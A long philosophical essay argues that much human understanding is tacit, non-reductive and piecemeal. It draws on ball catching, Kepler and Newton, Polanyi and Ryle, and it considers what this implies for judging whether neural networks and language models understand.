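# Tacit and piecemeal human understanding, and what it implies for judging machine understanding

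## The argument from human skill to machine understanding

A person who can catch a ball usually cannot give the equations of its flight. She watches the ball leave the thrower's hand and runs to the right place in time. Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another or, as *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) puts it, to see how it hangs together. They disagree about what grasping requires. It is hard to say whether the catcher understands anything about how balls move, because she acts on such dependences (between the speed of a throw and where the ball comes down, for example) without being able to state them. Computer systems that do a task well but show no sign of having the theory behind it raise the same difficulty.

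*Embodied Heuristics* lists the ball's initial angle and speed, its mass, the friction of the air and the acceleration due to gravity as inputs for calculating where it will land, and the formula still leaves out wind and spin. Nobody on a playing field has these figures, and good players cannot say what they use instead. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought themselves above average at ball games how they would know whether to stay put, run in or run back for a ball thrown from 20 metres away. Only one, a physics graduate student working from first principles, named the right cue, the changing angle of the catcher's gaze, and he was wrong about how catchers use it. Some of the others attributed their skill to experience, and the rest had a false theory about the highest point of the ball's flight.

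David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, thinks that the catcher does understand something. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), he suspects that most human understanding is tacit, meaning that it guides what people do even though they cannot state it. His own catcher is a physicist who knows the equations but does not use them while the ball is in the air. Another of his examples is a chess grandmaster, who relies on recognising patterns in a position and cannot search through all the possible continuations. Freeborn takes a similar view of neural networks, the trained systems behind most current AI. He holds that they often understand the things they make predictions about, in the sense that they predict from an adequate internal model and not from luck or memorisation. (An internal model is a structure inside a person or machine that mirrors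 some relations in the world and is used for prediction or action.) But they fall short of what he calls the ideal of scientific understanding, which people state explicitly, derive from more basic principles and unify under a few general rules.

In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) take that ideal as the pattern for human understanding in general. They describe the development of human understanding as a movement towards compressed causal models of the world, like the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravity. They think people have a strong innate drive for this kind of understanding, in everyday life as well as in science. They wrote that machines at the time lacked the abilities such models give, apart from limited signs of them in the largest systems, but they left open the possibility that statistical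 correlation on an enormous scale might amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. They also report a 2022 survey in which 51 per cent of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed.

A person can catch a ball very well without having a concise causal account of its flight, which is awkward for the view that understanding requires such an account. Part of the disagreement about machine understanding is about what human understanding involves.

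### The same-standard argument

Freeborn's remarks about human skill supply the material for an argument about machines, although he does not set it out in steps. It goes like this:

1. Much human competence is tacit. Much of it is also non-reductive: people do not derive it from a more fundamental account of the same thing.
2. Much human competence is piecemeal: it consists of separate parts, each reliable in a limited range of cases, with no common principle behind them.
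3. Competence of this sort is still understanding.
4. The standard for understanding must not depend on whether the candidate is a person or a machine.

Therefore, being tacit, non-reductive or piecemeal does not by itself disqualify a machine from understanding.

The argument works by counterexample. Someone who denies that a machine understands arithmetic because its arithmetic is a patchwork of tricks assumes that no patchwork is understanding. A single person who understands something in a patchwork way refutes that rule for people and, given that the same standard applies to both, for machines. So the argument needs only "some" where the premises have "much". The stronger word is there because a critic can dismiss one odd case as borderline, but would find it harder to dismiss walking, speaking and most of what people know about the things around them.

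The premises are not equally secure. The claims that much human skill is tacit and that much of it is piecemeal are both empirical. The results of Reed and colleagues are the right kind of evidence for the first, but Freeborn himself hedges on the second, calling human understanding "tacit, non-reductive, and probably piecemeal". The premise that such competence counts as understanding is philosophical, and he mostly asserts it. He does say that the physicist's brain has captured real regularities in the ball's motion, well enough for her to adjust to its subtleties in a fraction of a second. He answers the worry that her skill would probably fail on the Moon by pointing out that Newton's laws also have a limited range and fail for a ball near the speed of light. This is a fair reply to the objection that a limited range rules out understanding, but it does not settle whether tracking a regularity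 is enough for understanding, or only for skill.

Under a common standard, a critic may not excuse a feature in people and then hold the same feature against a machine. The critic may still require consciousness or the right history of contact with the thing understood, both of which Chen and colleagues list as possible requirements, as long as the critic requires them of people too. A machine might then fail where the catcher passes, for reasons unrelated to piecemeal understanding.

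Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, also raise a question about evidence. They accept that the human mind, too, does many things at once. But they argue that in people the capacities associated with understanding reliably occur together, so someone who can explain a thing can usually also predict it, control it and work out what has gone wrong with it. A language model can have one of these capacities without the others, so a good explanation is a poor guide to the rest. Queloz and Beckmann do not conclude that a system with many separate mechanisms cannot understand, and they object to Freeborn's word "fractured" because having many mechanisms need not be a defect. Their point does not refute the argument, but it means that applying one standard to people and machines may require different tests.

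None of this shows that any machine understands anything. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of measurements. EQUATION computes the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air friction. LOOK-UP is about as piecemeal as a system can be, with a separate entry for each case, and it derives none of its answers. By the same-standard argument, neither fact is enough to rule out understanding. But unless understanding is only a matter of test scores, LOOK-UP still lacks something, because it doesn't represent how distance depends on time and has no answer for a time outside its table. Rejecting a bad objection to machine understanding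 therefore leaves room for good ones. Showing that a machine does understand requires an account of what understanding is and evidence that the machine meets it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite mistakes, and the same-standard argument helps only against the second.

### Three contrasts

The debate involves three contrasts that writers often confuse: tacit versus explicit, non-reductive versus reductive, and piecemeal versus unified. Each can vary while the other two stay fixed, as the examples of four people who know something about balls will show.

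A physics student writes down Newton's laws, derives from them how far a dropped ball falls, and applies the same laws to thrown and rolling balls. Her understanding is a small example of the scientific ideal because it is explicit, reductive and unified.

Understanding could be tacit and still be reductive and unified. *Embodied Heuristics* quotes Richard Dawkins's description of a ballplayer who behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations". Dawkins holds that something equivalent to the mathematics goes on below the level of consciousness. If that process started from Newton's laws for every ball, the player's understanding would be reductive and unified, even though he could not state any of it. The idea is coherent, although the evidence is against real players working this way.

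A third person drops balls from many heights, times them, and finds that the distance grows with the square of the time. Her rule is explicit and covers every ball she drops, but it is not reductive, because she takes it as a bare fact. According to Freeborn, Kepler likewise treated the planets' elliptical orbits as a basic geometrical fact, which Newton later derived from an inverse-square force.

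The last of the four looks after a sports ground and keeps a notebook. One page derives the fall of a ball from the law of gravitation, and another derives its bounce from the molecular structure of rubber. Everything in the notebook is explicit and everything in it is reductive, but no principle in it covers both pages, and evidence for one lends no support to the other. It is piecemeal. (A deeper physics may well connect the two. It is not in the notebook.)

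Reed and colleagues hold that in real catching, one procedure covers every ball coming straight at the catcher, whether it will fall short, carry over her head or arrive in her hands. On that account, the skill is tacit, non-reductive and, within its range, unified. So the standard example of tacit skill supports the argument's first premise but not its second, which needs other cases. Freeborn describes catching as the brain's modelling of "a mosaic of vague and overlapping structural regularities", but he cites no evidence that it is a mosaic, and he seems to have assumed that the skill is piecemeal as well as tacit.

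Elsewhere he is more careful, noting that tacit and non-reductive understanding do not always go together, although reductive understanding is more likely to be explicit. But when he lists the ways in which neural networks fall short of the ideal, he uses "non-reducibility" to describe a patchwork of local rules without general principles, which is a lack of unity. The labels matter because mixing them up makes it easy to mistake evidence of one feature for evidence of another. A critic who finds that a machine cannot explain its answers has shown, at most, that its competence is tacit. Whether it is also piecemeal depends on what produces the answers, and researchers have to look inside the machine to find that out.

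### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and (in the most common design) passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In Freeborn's example, the network takes a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 numbers and outputs a probability that it shows a cat. Nobody has to write a rule for cats, because during training a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers for many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Researchers then test the network on pictures kept out of training. A good score on these pictures suggests that the weights encode some regularity and not merely a record of the training examples.

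A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer and act on requests. Mitchell and Krakauer say such models have billions to trillions of weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, transforms these lists through its layers, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Queloz and Beckmann describe the middle of this process as many mechanisms working in parallel, some more reliable than others. Each mechanism reads from a shared running record, the residual stream, and adds its result for later layers to use.

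A developer with the model can read every weight and every activation (an intermediate number the model computes), but these numbers come without labels. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply them. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) divides this work into the study of features, which are recognisable properties of the input that the activations encode, and the study of circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one identifiable procedure.

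Suppose a network uses a film of the start of a ball's flight to predict where the ball will land. A researcher might train a second, much smaller network, known as a probe, to read the ball's speed from the first network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the first network might not use it. To find out, the researcher alters the activations until the probe reads a higher speed, without changing the film, and checks whether the predicted landing point moves further out. Freeborn stresses that probes mainly show that information is present, whereas interventions mainly show that the behaviour depends on it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches activation patching, a method of intervention, together with circuit analysis, as a way to verify which internal procedure causes a given behaviour.

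Freeborn classes trained networks as technically symbolic, roughly because their weights specify an exact function, even though the symbols rarely correspond to the natural variables of the subject. But if "tacit" means that whoever has the skill cannot state what guides it, being able to print out the weights does not make a network's competence explicit, just as a complete chart of the catcher's neurons would not make her skill explicit. Language models are a more complicated case because they can fluently explain their own answers. Such an explanation may or may not match the circuits that produced the answer. Some of the ballplayers in Reed's study likewise gave a confident theory that had nothing to do with how they catch.

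Evidence from inside language models is so far mixed. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude that the models contain forms of organisation that can support the kind of unification associated with understanding, but that they differ from human minds in running many dissimilar mechanisms side by side. Freeborn's cases come from geometry, planetary orbits, arithmetic and a board game, where it is clear what the network is supposed to model. He leaves language models for later work because they raise two questions that need different evidence: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it any understanding of the world that language describes.

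## The scientific ideal of understanding

Freeborn measures neural networks against an ideal that combines explicit statement, derivation from more basic principles, and unification. He says that philosophers and scientists have often favoured this ideal, but he does not claim that most scientific models meet it.

When a law is stated explicitly, other people can check it, correct it and build on it, whereas someone who is good at catching a ball can pass on very little of what guides her. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can also apply the law to a case its author never thought of. These are large advantages for a community of scientists. It is less clear that they deepen an individual's understanding, since a student can recite a law with little idea what it means.

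Derivation and unification take longer to explain, and Freeborn's own example, the motion of the planets, is a good way into both.

### From Brahe's tables to Newton's laws

In the late sixteenth century Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets more accurately than anyone before him. According to Freeborn, Brahe could say where Mars had been and could predict its position by interpolating between his observations, but he had no principle behind the numbers. Freeborn still credits Brahe with some understanding. This is slightly at odds with Freeborn's view that pure memorisation gives none, so Brahe's understanding must come from the interpolation. Brahe assumed that Mars moves smoothly between recorded positions, which is a real but modest regularity that is not an entry in any table.

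Johannes Kepler worked from Brahe's records and arrived at three laws. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. And the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the long axis of the ellipse). If *T* is the period in years and *a* is the distance in Earth–Sun distances, both are 1 for the Earth, and the third law becomes

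*T*² = *a*³

Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. The cube of 1.524 is 3.540, and the square root of that is 1.88. Mars should therefore take about 1.88 years, or 687 days, to orbit the Sun, which matches the observed period.

| Planet | Distance (Earth–Sun distances) | Period by Kepler's law (years) | Measured period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
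| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.87 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 29.45 |

For these four planets, a plain list of periods works as well as the law, but the law works better for a body that is not on the list. Astronomers found Ceres between Mars and Jupiter in 1801, at a distance of 2.77. Someone who had only the list might draw a straight line between Mars and Jupiter and estimate a period of 5.3 years, while Kepler's law correctly gives 4.6. The straight line does worse past the end of the list. Extended from Jupiter and Saturn to Uranus, at 19.19, it gives 69 years, while the law correctly gives 84. A cleverer reader could plot the logarithms of the distances and periods and notice that the points fall on a line with a slope of 3/2, but that relationship is Kepler's law.

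The law is also shorter than the list. Freeborn borrows a measure of this from information theory, on which a hypothesis *H* compresses the data *D* when

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

*L* stands for length, so the hypothesis plus any details it leaves open must take less space than the data written out in full. An astronomer who has the law can delete the column of periods, which saves very little space for four planets but a great deal for a catalogue of several hundred thousand asteroids.

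Nothing in Kepler's laws says why they hold. Newton derived them from his laws of motion and an inverse-square force, and for a circular orbit the derivation of the third law takes a few lines. A planet of mass *m* moving at speed *v* in a circle of radius *r* needs a force of *mv*²/*r* towards the centre to keep it there. The Sun, with mass *M*, supplies a force of *GMm*/*r*², where *G* is a constant. The planet's speed is the circumference divided by the period, 2π*r*/*T*. Setting the two forces equal and putting in this speed gives

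*T*² = (4π²/*GM*) *r*³

The planet's mass has cancelled out, so a heavy planet and a light one at the same distance take the same time to orbit. Newton could not say why the force follows an inverse square. Freeborn credits Gauss with the next step, which was to explain that a field spreading evenly from a point through three-dimensional space weakens with the square of the distance, because the surface area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius.

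Newton's derivation lets us answer questions that Kepler's law leaves open. If the Sun had four times its mass, Mars at its present distance would complete an orbit in 0.94 years. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance and the Earth's year stayed the same, Mars would take 2.32 years. According to Woodward (1997), a good explanation must let us answer such questions by showing how the outcome would change if the starting conditions changed, not merely that the outcome was likely. Chen and colleagues report that he thinks talk of "grasping" comes down to the ability to answer these questions. Successful prediction is not enough. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer needle, but pushing the needle down by hand would not cause one.

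Woodward's test ranks Newton above Kepler and Kepler above Brahe, as one would expect. Brahe's tables give no information about a planet in some other orbit. Kepler's law covers a change in a planet's distance from the Sun, and Newton's theory also covers a change in the Sun's mass. But the test requires only the right answers, so someone might pass it, for some range of changes, without stating a law or deriving anything.

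### Reduction and unification

Philosophers call what Newton did to Kepler's laws a reduction. The standard account, from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), treats a reduction as a logical deduction of the older theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intertheory Relations in Physics*). Nagel sets two conditions. The laws of the reduced theory must follow from those of the more basic theory, together with suitable auxiliary assumptions. And where the reduced theory uses a term that the basic one lacks, a linking principle, or "bridge law", must connect that term to the basic theory's terms. Mechanics has no term for temperature, for example, so deriving the behaviour of gases from the motion of molecules requires a principle that ties a gas's temperature to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

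The best-known reductions do not quite satisfy the first condition. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre, so it increases slightly as the body falls. The change is only about three parts in 100,000 over a drop of 100 metres, but the two theories still contradict each other, so neither can be validly deduced from the other. In 1967, Kenneth Schaffner proposed that the basic theory should instead have to yield a corrected version of the old one. This version must stay close to the old theory, predict more accurately, and explain both where the old theory went wrong and why it worked so well.

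Kepler's third law is also only approximately true. Jupiter pulls on the Sun as well as the Sun on Jupiter, and including this in the Newtonian calculation makes Jupiter's period about two days shorter, which accounts for the last digit in the table. So "reductive", in the scientific ideal, should mean that someone can derive a close approximation to the regularity, because Newton's own explanation wouldn't qualify if the derivation had to be exact.

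In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) argues that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as given. Deriving a law from a theory is not enough by itself. If the theory of gases as moving molecules explained only the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, he thinks it would replace one brute fact with another, and nobody would understand gases any better. But the same laws of mechanics also yield Graham's law about how gases diffuse, the heat capacities of gases, Kepler's laws and Galileo's law.

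The Moon's orbit illustrates the link between Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a ball in someone's hand. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3600 of the dropped ball's 9.8 metres per second per second, which is about 0.0027. The size and period of the Moon's orbit give the same figure, so a single law explains the ball's fall and the Moon's orbit, which had seemed to be separate facts.

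Counting facts is difficult because someone could join four laws with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman would still count it as at least four because the grounds for accepting each law are independent, meaning that a scientist could have sufficient evidence for any one of them without having it for the others. He admits that he has nothing very illuminating to say about when grounds are independent.

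Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, thinks that Friedman was broadly right but that his version ran into technical difficulties. Kitcher counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is a derivation with blanks in it and instructions for filling them. For example, leaving the planet's name and distance blank turns the derivation of Mars's period into a pattern that also works for Venus and, with Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's, for Jupiter's moons. The best set of explanations draws the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. Kitcher also requires the patterns to be stringent, because one loose enough to fit any argument would unify nothing. He does not allow patterns to be used selectively, because he thinks a person who accepts the derivation for Mars but rejects the same one for Venus has incoherent views about explanation.

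Kitcher treats unity as a matter of degree. He gives no formula for weighing the number of patterns against their stringency and the number of conclusions, and he allows that there may sometimes be no fact about which set of patterns unifies best. Friedman describes the kind of understanding that science provides, which he calls global because it concerns the whole picture of nature. He therefore offers no verdict on someone who understands one small thing well but has no such picture.

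### A threshold or the top of a scale

Hardly anyone would deny that Kepler understood something about the planets, even though he could not derive his laws from Newton's mechanics or anything like it. This suggests that the ideal is the top of a scale rather than a threshold. The philosophers Kareem Khalifa and Christoph Kelp have each worked out what such a scale might look like, starting from opposite ends.

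Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), starts with the minimum a person needs to understand why something is so. Above that minimum, a person who grasps more of the correct explanations, and more of the relations between them, understands better, other things being equal. Understanding is ideal when it is logically impossible for anyone to understand better. In *What Do You Understand* (2018), he describes understanding as approximating, to varying degrees, scientific knowledge of an explanation. How close someone must come to the ideal before it is true to say that she "understands" depends on the context. Khalifa says he knows little more about why his own car moves than that he presses the pedal, which counts as understanding on the roads of Vermont but not in a repair shop.

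Kelp's *Understanding Phenomena* (2015) defines maximal understanding of a phenomenon as fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of it, and lesser degrees of understanding as approximations to that. On Kelp's account, a person counts as understanding a phenomenon outright when she knows enough about it to perform some task that the context sets.

Khalifa calls the difference in starting point merely methodological, but the two accounts also differ in what they measure. Khalifa grades understanding by explanations, whereas Kelp offers his account as a rival to those that make knowledge of explanations the key. Brahe, for example, knew a great deal about Mars but could explain very little of it. He would rank low on Kelp's scale, but still have a place on it, because his knowledge was extensive but poorly connected. On Khalifa's scale, he may not reach the minimum for understanding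 why Mars moves as it does. Freeborn's verdict on Brahe is closer to Kelp's. The underlying question is whether understanding requires explanation at all.

Neither of them says that someone must meet the three-part ideal to understand something. Khalifa lists unification among the things that only some explanations do, depending on the discipline and the question, rather than among his general conditions for a correct explanation. He also limits his account to understanding why, and leaves out understanding how to do something, such as play the trumpet. So even if a ball catcher scored zero on his scale, that would not be a judgment of her skill.

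Understanding also need not be measured on a single scale. *Explicating objectual understanding* distinguishes three things that vary by degree: how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in holding it. One person may do better than someone else in one respect and worse in another. Khalifa describes a similar case, in which one person has a very accurate explanation but little evidence for it, and another has a less accurate explanation but good evidence. He concedes that there may be no clear way to say who understands better. We therefore learn very little about how well someone understands from the fact that she falls short of the ideal.

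### Whether science meets the ideal

Nancy Cartwright has argued for decades that physics is less unified than its admirers suppose. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she holds that the laws of physics apply where an engineer, or a lucky arrangement of nature, keeps other influences out. The planets are a lucky arrangement because they are enormously far apart and almost nothing slows them down. A banknote blowing across a city square, an example she takes from Otto Neurath, is not shielded in this way. No physicist can derive where it will land, and Cartwright sees no good reason to assume that mechanics contains the derivation. The usual reply is that Newton's laws hold for the banknote too, and the wind just makes the calculation too hard. The success of mechanics in simpler cases is some evidence for this reply, though it is an extrapolation. Even if the reply is right, what physicists can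 do with banknotes remains piecemeal.

In *Wandering Significance* (2006), Mark Wilson describes classical mechanics as a façade. It looks like one theory from a distance, but up close it is a set of local methods, and physicists switch to another method where one stops working. Textbooks treat a body as a point in one chapter, as rigid in another and as flexible in a third. Treating the Earth as a point works very well for calculating the length of the year, but it can't explain the tides, which arise because the Moon pulls harder on the Earth's near side than on its far side.

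Newton's mechanics is still more unified than Brahe's tables. Its patches have a good deal in common, including the law of gravitation, and by Kitcher's measure it yields an enormous number of conclusions from few patterns. But if Wilson is right, the standard example of a unified theory is partly a patchwork, and it is still the best understanding anyone has of how ordinary bodies move. Freeborn similarly says that scientists routinely accept piecemeal and non-reductive models that capture the right dependences at the level they care about. One of his candidates for a law without a straightforward reduction is the relation between a galaxy's brightness and its rotation speed, though he grants that this example is contentious.

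Catherine Elgin's objection concerns truth. In *True Enough* (2017), she points to models such as the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, yet physicists understand real gases partly through this model. Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and does not regard them as flaws that science will eventually remove. By contrast, *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti 2022) includes truth among five necessary conditions for ideal understanding. Any understanding that essentially contains such falsehoods would then always fall short of the ideal.

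Those who think that understanding must be accurate reply, as Chen and colleagues summarise, that the inaccurate part of a helpful idealisation is not what makes it helpful. Michael Strevens has worked this out for gases. A model that ignores collisions between molecules still yields Boyle's law, and so conveys the truth that the collisions make no difference to the law. The same goes for treating Mars as a point, because Newton proved that a sphere made of uniform shells attracts other bodies as if all its mass were at the centre, and Mars is nearly such a sphere.

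The reply is convincing where somebody can state the truth that the falsehood conveys, as in these two cases, but weaker where a false model works and nobody knows why. Elgin can also say that physicists reason with the false model, and often could not do the calculation any other way. Even if the reply succeeded completely, it would show only that what physicists understand is true. They would still be getting their truths about the Earth from incompatible models, one in which it is a point and another in which it bends.

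## Tacit knowledge and knowing how

A ball catcher falls short of the scientific ideal most obviously because she cannot state what she knows. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that scientists cannot fully state what they know either. He set out his account in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and returned to it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1966) says in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that the account grew out of doubts about scientific method. Scientists have no rules for finding a good idea for an inquiry, and no firm rules for accepting or abandoning a hypothesis, yet they often guess right. Polanyi concluded that they rely on the same powers people use in seeing, when they combine many clues without attending to them.

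### Attending from the parts to the whole

Someone hammering in a nail watches the nail. She also feels the handle press against her palm and needs that feeling to aim, but she is not attending to it. Tsoukas (2002) explains in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* that, in Polanyi's terms, she has focal awareness of the nail and subsidiary awareness of the feelings in her hand. She attends *from* the feelings *to* the nail. If she attends to her palm instead, her hammering becomes clumsy, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play at all.

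People recognise faces in the same way. Most of us could pick out a friend in a large crowd without being able to say which features we recognise her by. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) describes how the British police helped witnesses assemble a likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. Even then, the picture was only one clue among others.

Polanyi thought that instruction could help with such skills, but that the pupil always has to discover something the teacher could not tell her. A learner driver can memorise the manual, but it helps only once she has worked out what it refers to in the car, and by the time she drives well she no longer thinks about it. He held that every explicit statement depends on tacit knowledge in this way. An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict the position of Mars has to read her instruments and judge whether a small mismatch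 with the prediction matters, and the laws do not specify how to do either.

If Polanyi is right, nobody's understanding is fully explicit, and scientists can only aim to state as much as possible explicitly. Polanyi also identifies tacit knowing with understanding, provided that "understanding" includes the practical grasp people show in performing a skill. His view directly supports the claim that tacit competence is understanding only if we accept that condition, which a critic of the same-standard argument would reject.

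### The bicycle rule

Polanyi's most famous example is the cyclist. A rider who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the turn pushes her back up. *Personal Knowledge* gives a rule for how sharply she must turn: for a given angle of tilt, the curvature of her path is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. The rule follows from elementary mechanics. A bicycle that leans at an angle θ, while moving at speed *v* around a circle of radius *r*, neither falls further nor rises when

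tan θ = *v*²/(*gr*), or *r* = *v*²/(*g* tan θ)

where *g* is again the acceleration due to gravity. Curvature is 1/*r*, so doubling the speed divides it by four. At 5 metres per second, a rider tilted by 5 degrees needs a circle with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed the radius is only about 7 metres, which is why slow riders have to swing the handlebars so much further. (Strictly, this only stops the fall. To come upright, she has to turn a little more sharply.)

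Very few cyclists know this rule, and Polanyi says it would not help them if they did, because such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". He compares this to wearing spectacles that swap left and right. The wearer knows that she only has to transpose what she sees, but she still blunders about for days. Eventually she learns to see properly, without knowing how she does it.

A rule can describe what something does without playing any part in producing it. A riderless bicycle, pushed off at a suitable speed, will steer into a lean and right itself, though no rule is stored anywhere in it. So the cyclist's steering can fit the rule without the rule being somewhere in her head. *Personal Knowledge* encourages the idea that it is there by describing skilled people as observing rules that they do not know as such.

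### Four meanings of "tacit"

Sometimes "tacit" just means unstated. A cook who has never written down her soup recipe could dictate it to anyone who asked.

The cyclist's knowledge is tacit in a stronger sense, because she cannot state it even when questioned patiently. A physicist may be able to state it for her. Polanyi accepts that researchers who film and measure skilled movements can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, but he argues that the performer already knew how to do those acts and could not have said what they were.

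Polanyi warns against confusing tacit knowledge with unconscious knowledge, although "tacit" can also mean "unconscious". A skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of controlling every part of her body, although she cannot state the principles by which she keeps her balance. At the other extreme, he cites an experiment by Ralph Hefferline and his colleagues, in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times.

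Finally, people call a skill tacit when they think it does not depend on any stored rule. They may suppose that the cyclist's nerves and muscles respond to a tilt in roughly the right way, and that nothing in her represents speed, angle or curvature. Asking her questions will not settle whether this is true, because a person who cannot state a rule may still have one stored where she cannot report it, as Noam Chomsky believes speakers do with their grammar.

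The same-standard argument requires only that knowledge be tacit in the sense that people cannot state what guides them. Researchers can test this fairly easily by asking people what they do and comparing the answers with what they actually do. It is much harder to determine whether people have a rule inside them.

### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had reached a similar view of skill by another route. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", which he took to be the view that acting intelligently means first considering some truth or rule and then acting on it. His main argument is that this would make intelligent action impossible. Applied to a chess player, it goes like this:

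1. Suppose that a move is intelligent only if the player first considers a rule, and considers it intelligently.
2. A player who moves her king to safety intelligently must therefore have first considered some rule about the safety of kings.
3. But considering rules is also something that people do well or badly. A poor player thinks of a rule that does not fit the position.
4. So, by the supposition in step 1, she must first have considered another rule, about which rule to consider.
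5. The same goes for that rule, and for the next, and she never gets to move.

Since people do play chess, the supposition must be false. At some point the player has to do something intelligently without consulting anything first.

Ryle also adapted a story by Lewis Carroll about a student who understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The student accepts this but still does not see that the conclusion follows. No number of extra premises will help, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. The story bears on the scientific ideal because deriving Kepler's third law from Newton's theory also takes an ability that nobody can supply by adding lines to the derivation.

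The standard reply to the regress is that people can use knowledge without consulting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example from Carl Ginet (1975). A person leaving a room acts on her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing the door will open it, but she does so automatically, without putting the thought to herself. If knowledge of truths can guide action in this way, the regress never starts. Brian Weatherson and others have tried to revive the regress by pointing out that using the right knowledge at the right moment can be more or less intelligent, even when it isn't deliberate. Jason Stanley answers that if using knowledge of a truth takes know-how, then using know-how should take further know-how, so Ryle would face a regress too.

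The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle by saying that he was arguing against inner acts of considering truths, and that it begs the question against him to posit unobserved mental states that carry the same truths without any such act. On this reading, his modern opponents have changed the position he attacked. This seems fair to Ryle, but it limits what his argument can prove. His argument shows that intelligent action cannot always begin with consulting a rule, but not that the catcher or the cyclist lacks knowledge of truths, because that knowledge might guide her without her consulting it.

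### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

For about fifty years, most philosophers accepted Ryle's conclusion that knowing how to do something is different in kind from knowing that something is true. In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing-that. On their analysis, a person knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows is a way for her to swim.

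Part of the case for this is grammatical. Someone who knows *where* the piano is, or *whom* to call, knows a true answer to a question. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should mean that Mary knows an answer to the question of how she could play it. She doesn't need to know every answer, just as someone who knows only one recipe for pasta still knows how to make pasta.

The obvious objection is that a non-swimmer can point at a swimmer and know that *that* is a way for her to swim, but still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that she knows the relevant truth, but not in the right way. Someone who knows how to swim thinks of the method under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching a swimmer does not provide. Several critics find this obscure, and John Koethe suspects that it presupposes the knowing how it is supposed to explain. Carlotta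 Pavese has tried to make it more definite by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the system can already carry out. On her account, a swimmer represents swimming practically if she represents it as a combination of things she can do. This is clearer, but the analysis now depends on a stock of basic abilities, which probably brings it closer to Ryle's view.

Stanley later tried to do without the practical mode. He suggested that the non-swimmer knows only how she could swim after training, whereas knowing how to swim requires knowing how she could swim in her present physical state. Ephraim Glick answered with the case of a good swimmer who forgets how she swims, though her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown if someone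 threw her into the pool.

Other critics dispute the grammatical argument. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for knowing how that is never followed by a question. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, says that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously, and he thinks more biological approaches to the mind are better placed to explain skill. Yuri Cath objects with an example in which Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a manual. The manual's author has filled it with false instructions, but the one page Charlie happens to read is correct. Most philosophers would deny that a belief acquired by such luck is knowledge, yet Charlie seems to know how to change the bulb. A 2019 survey of people's intuitions about such cases had mixed results.

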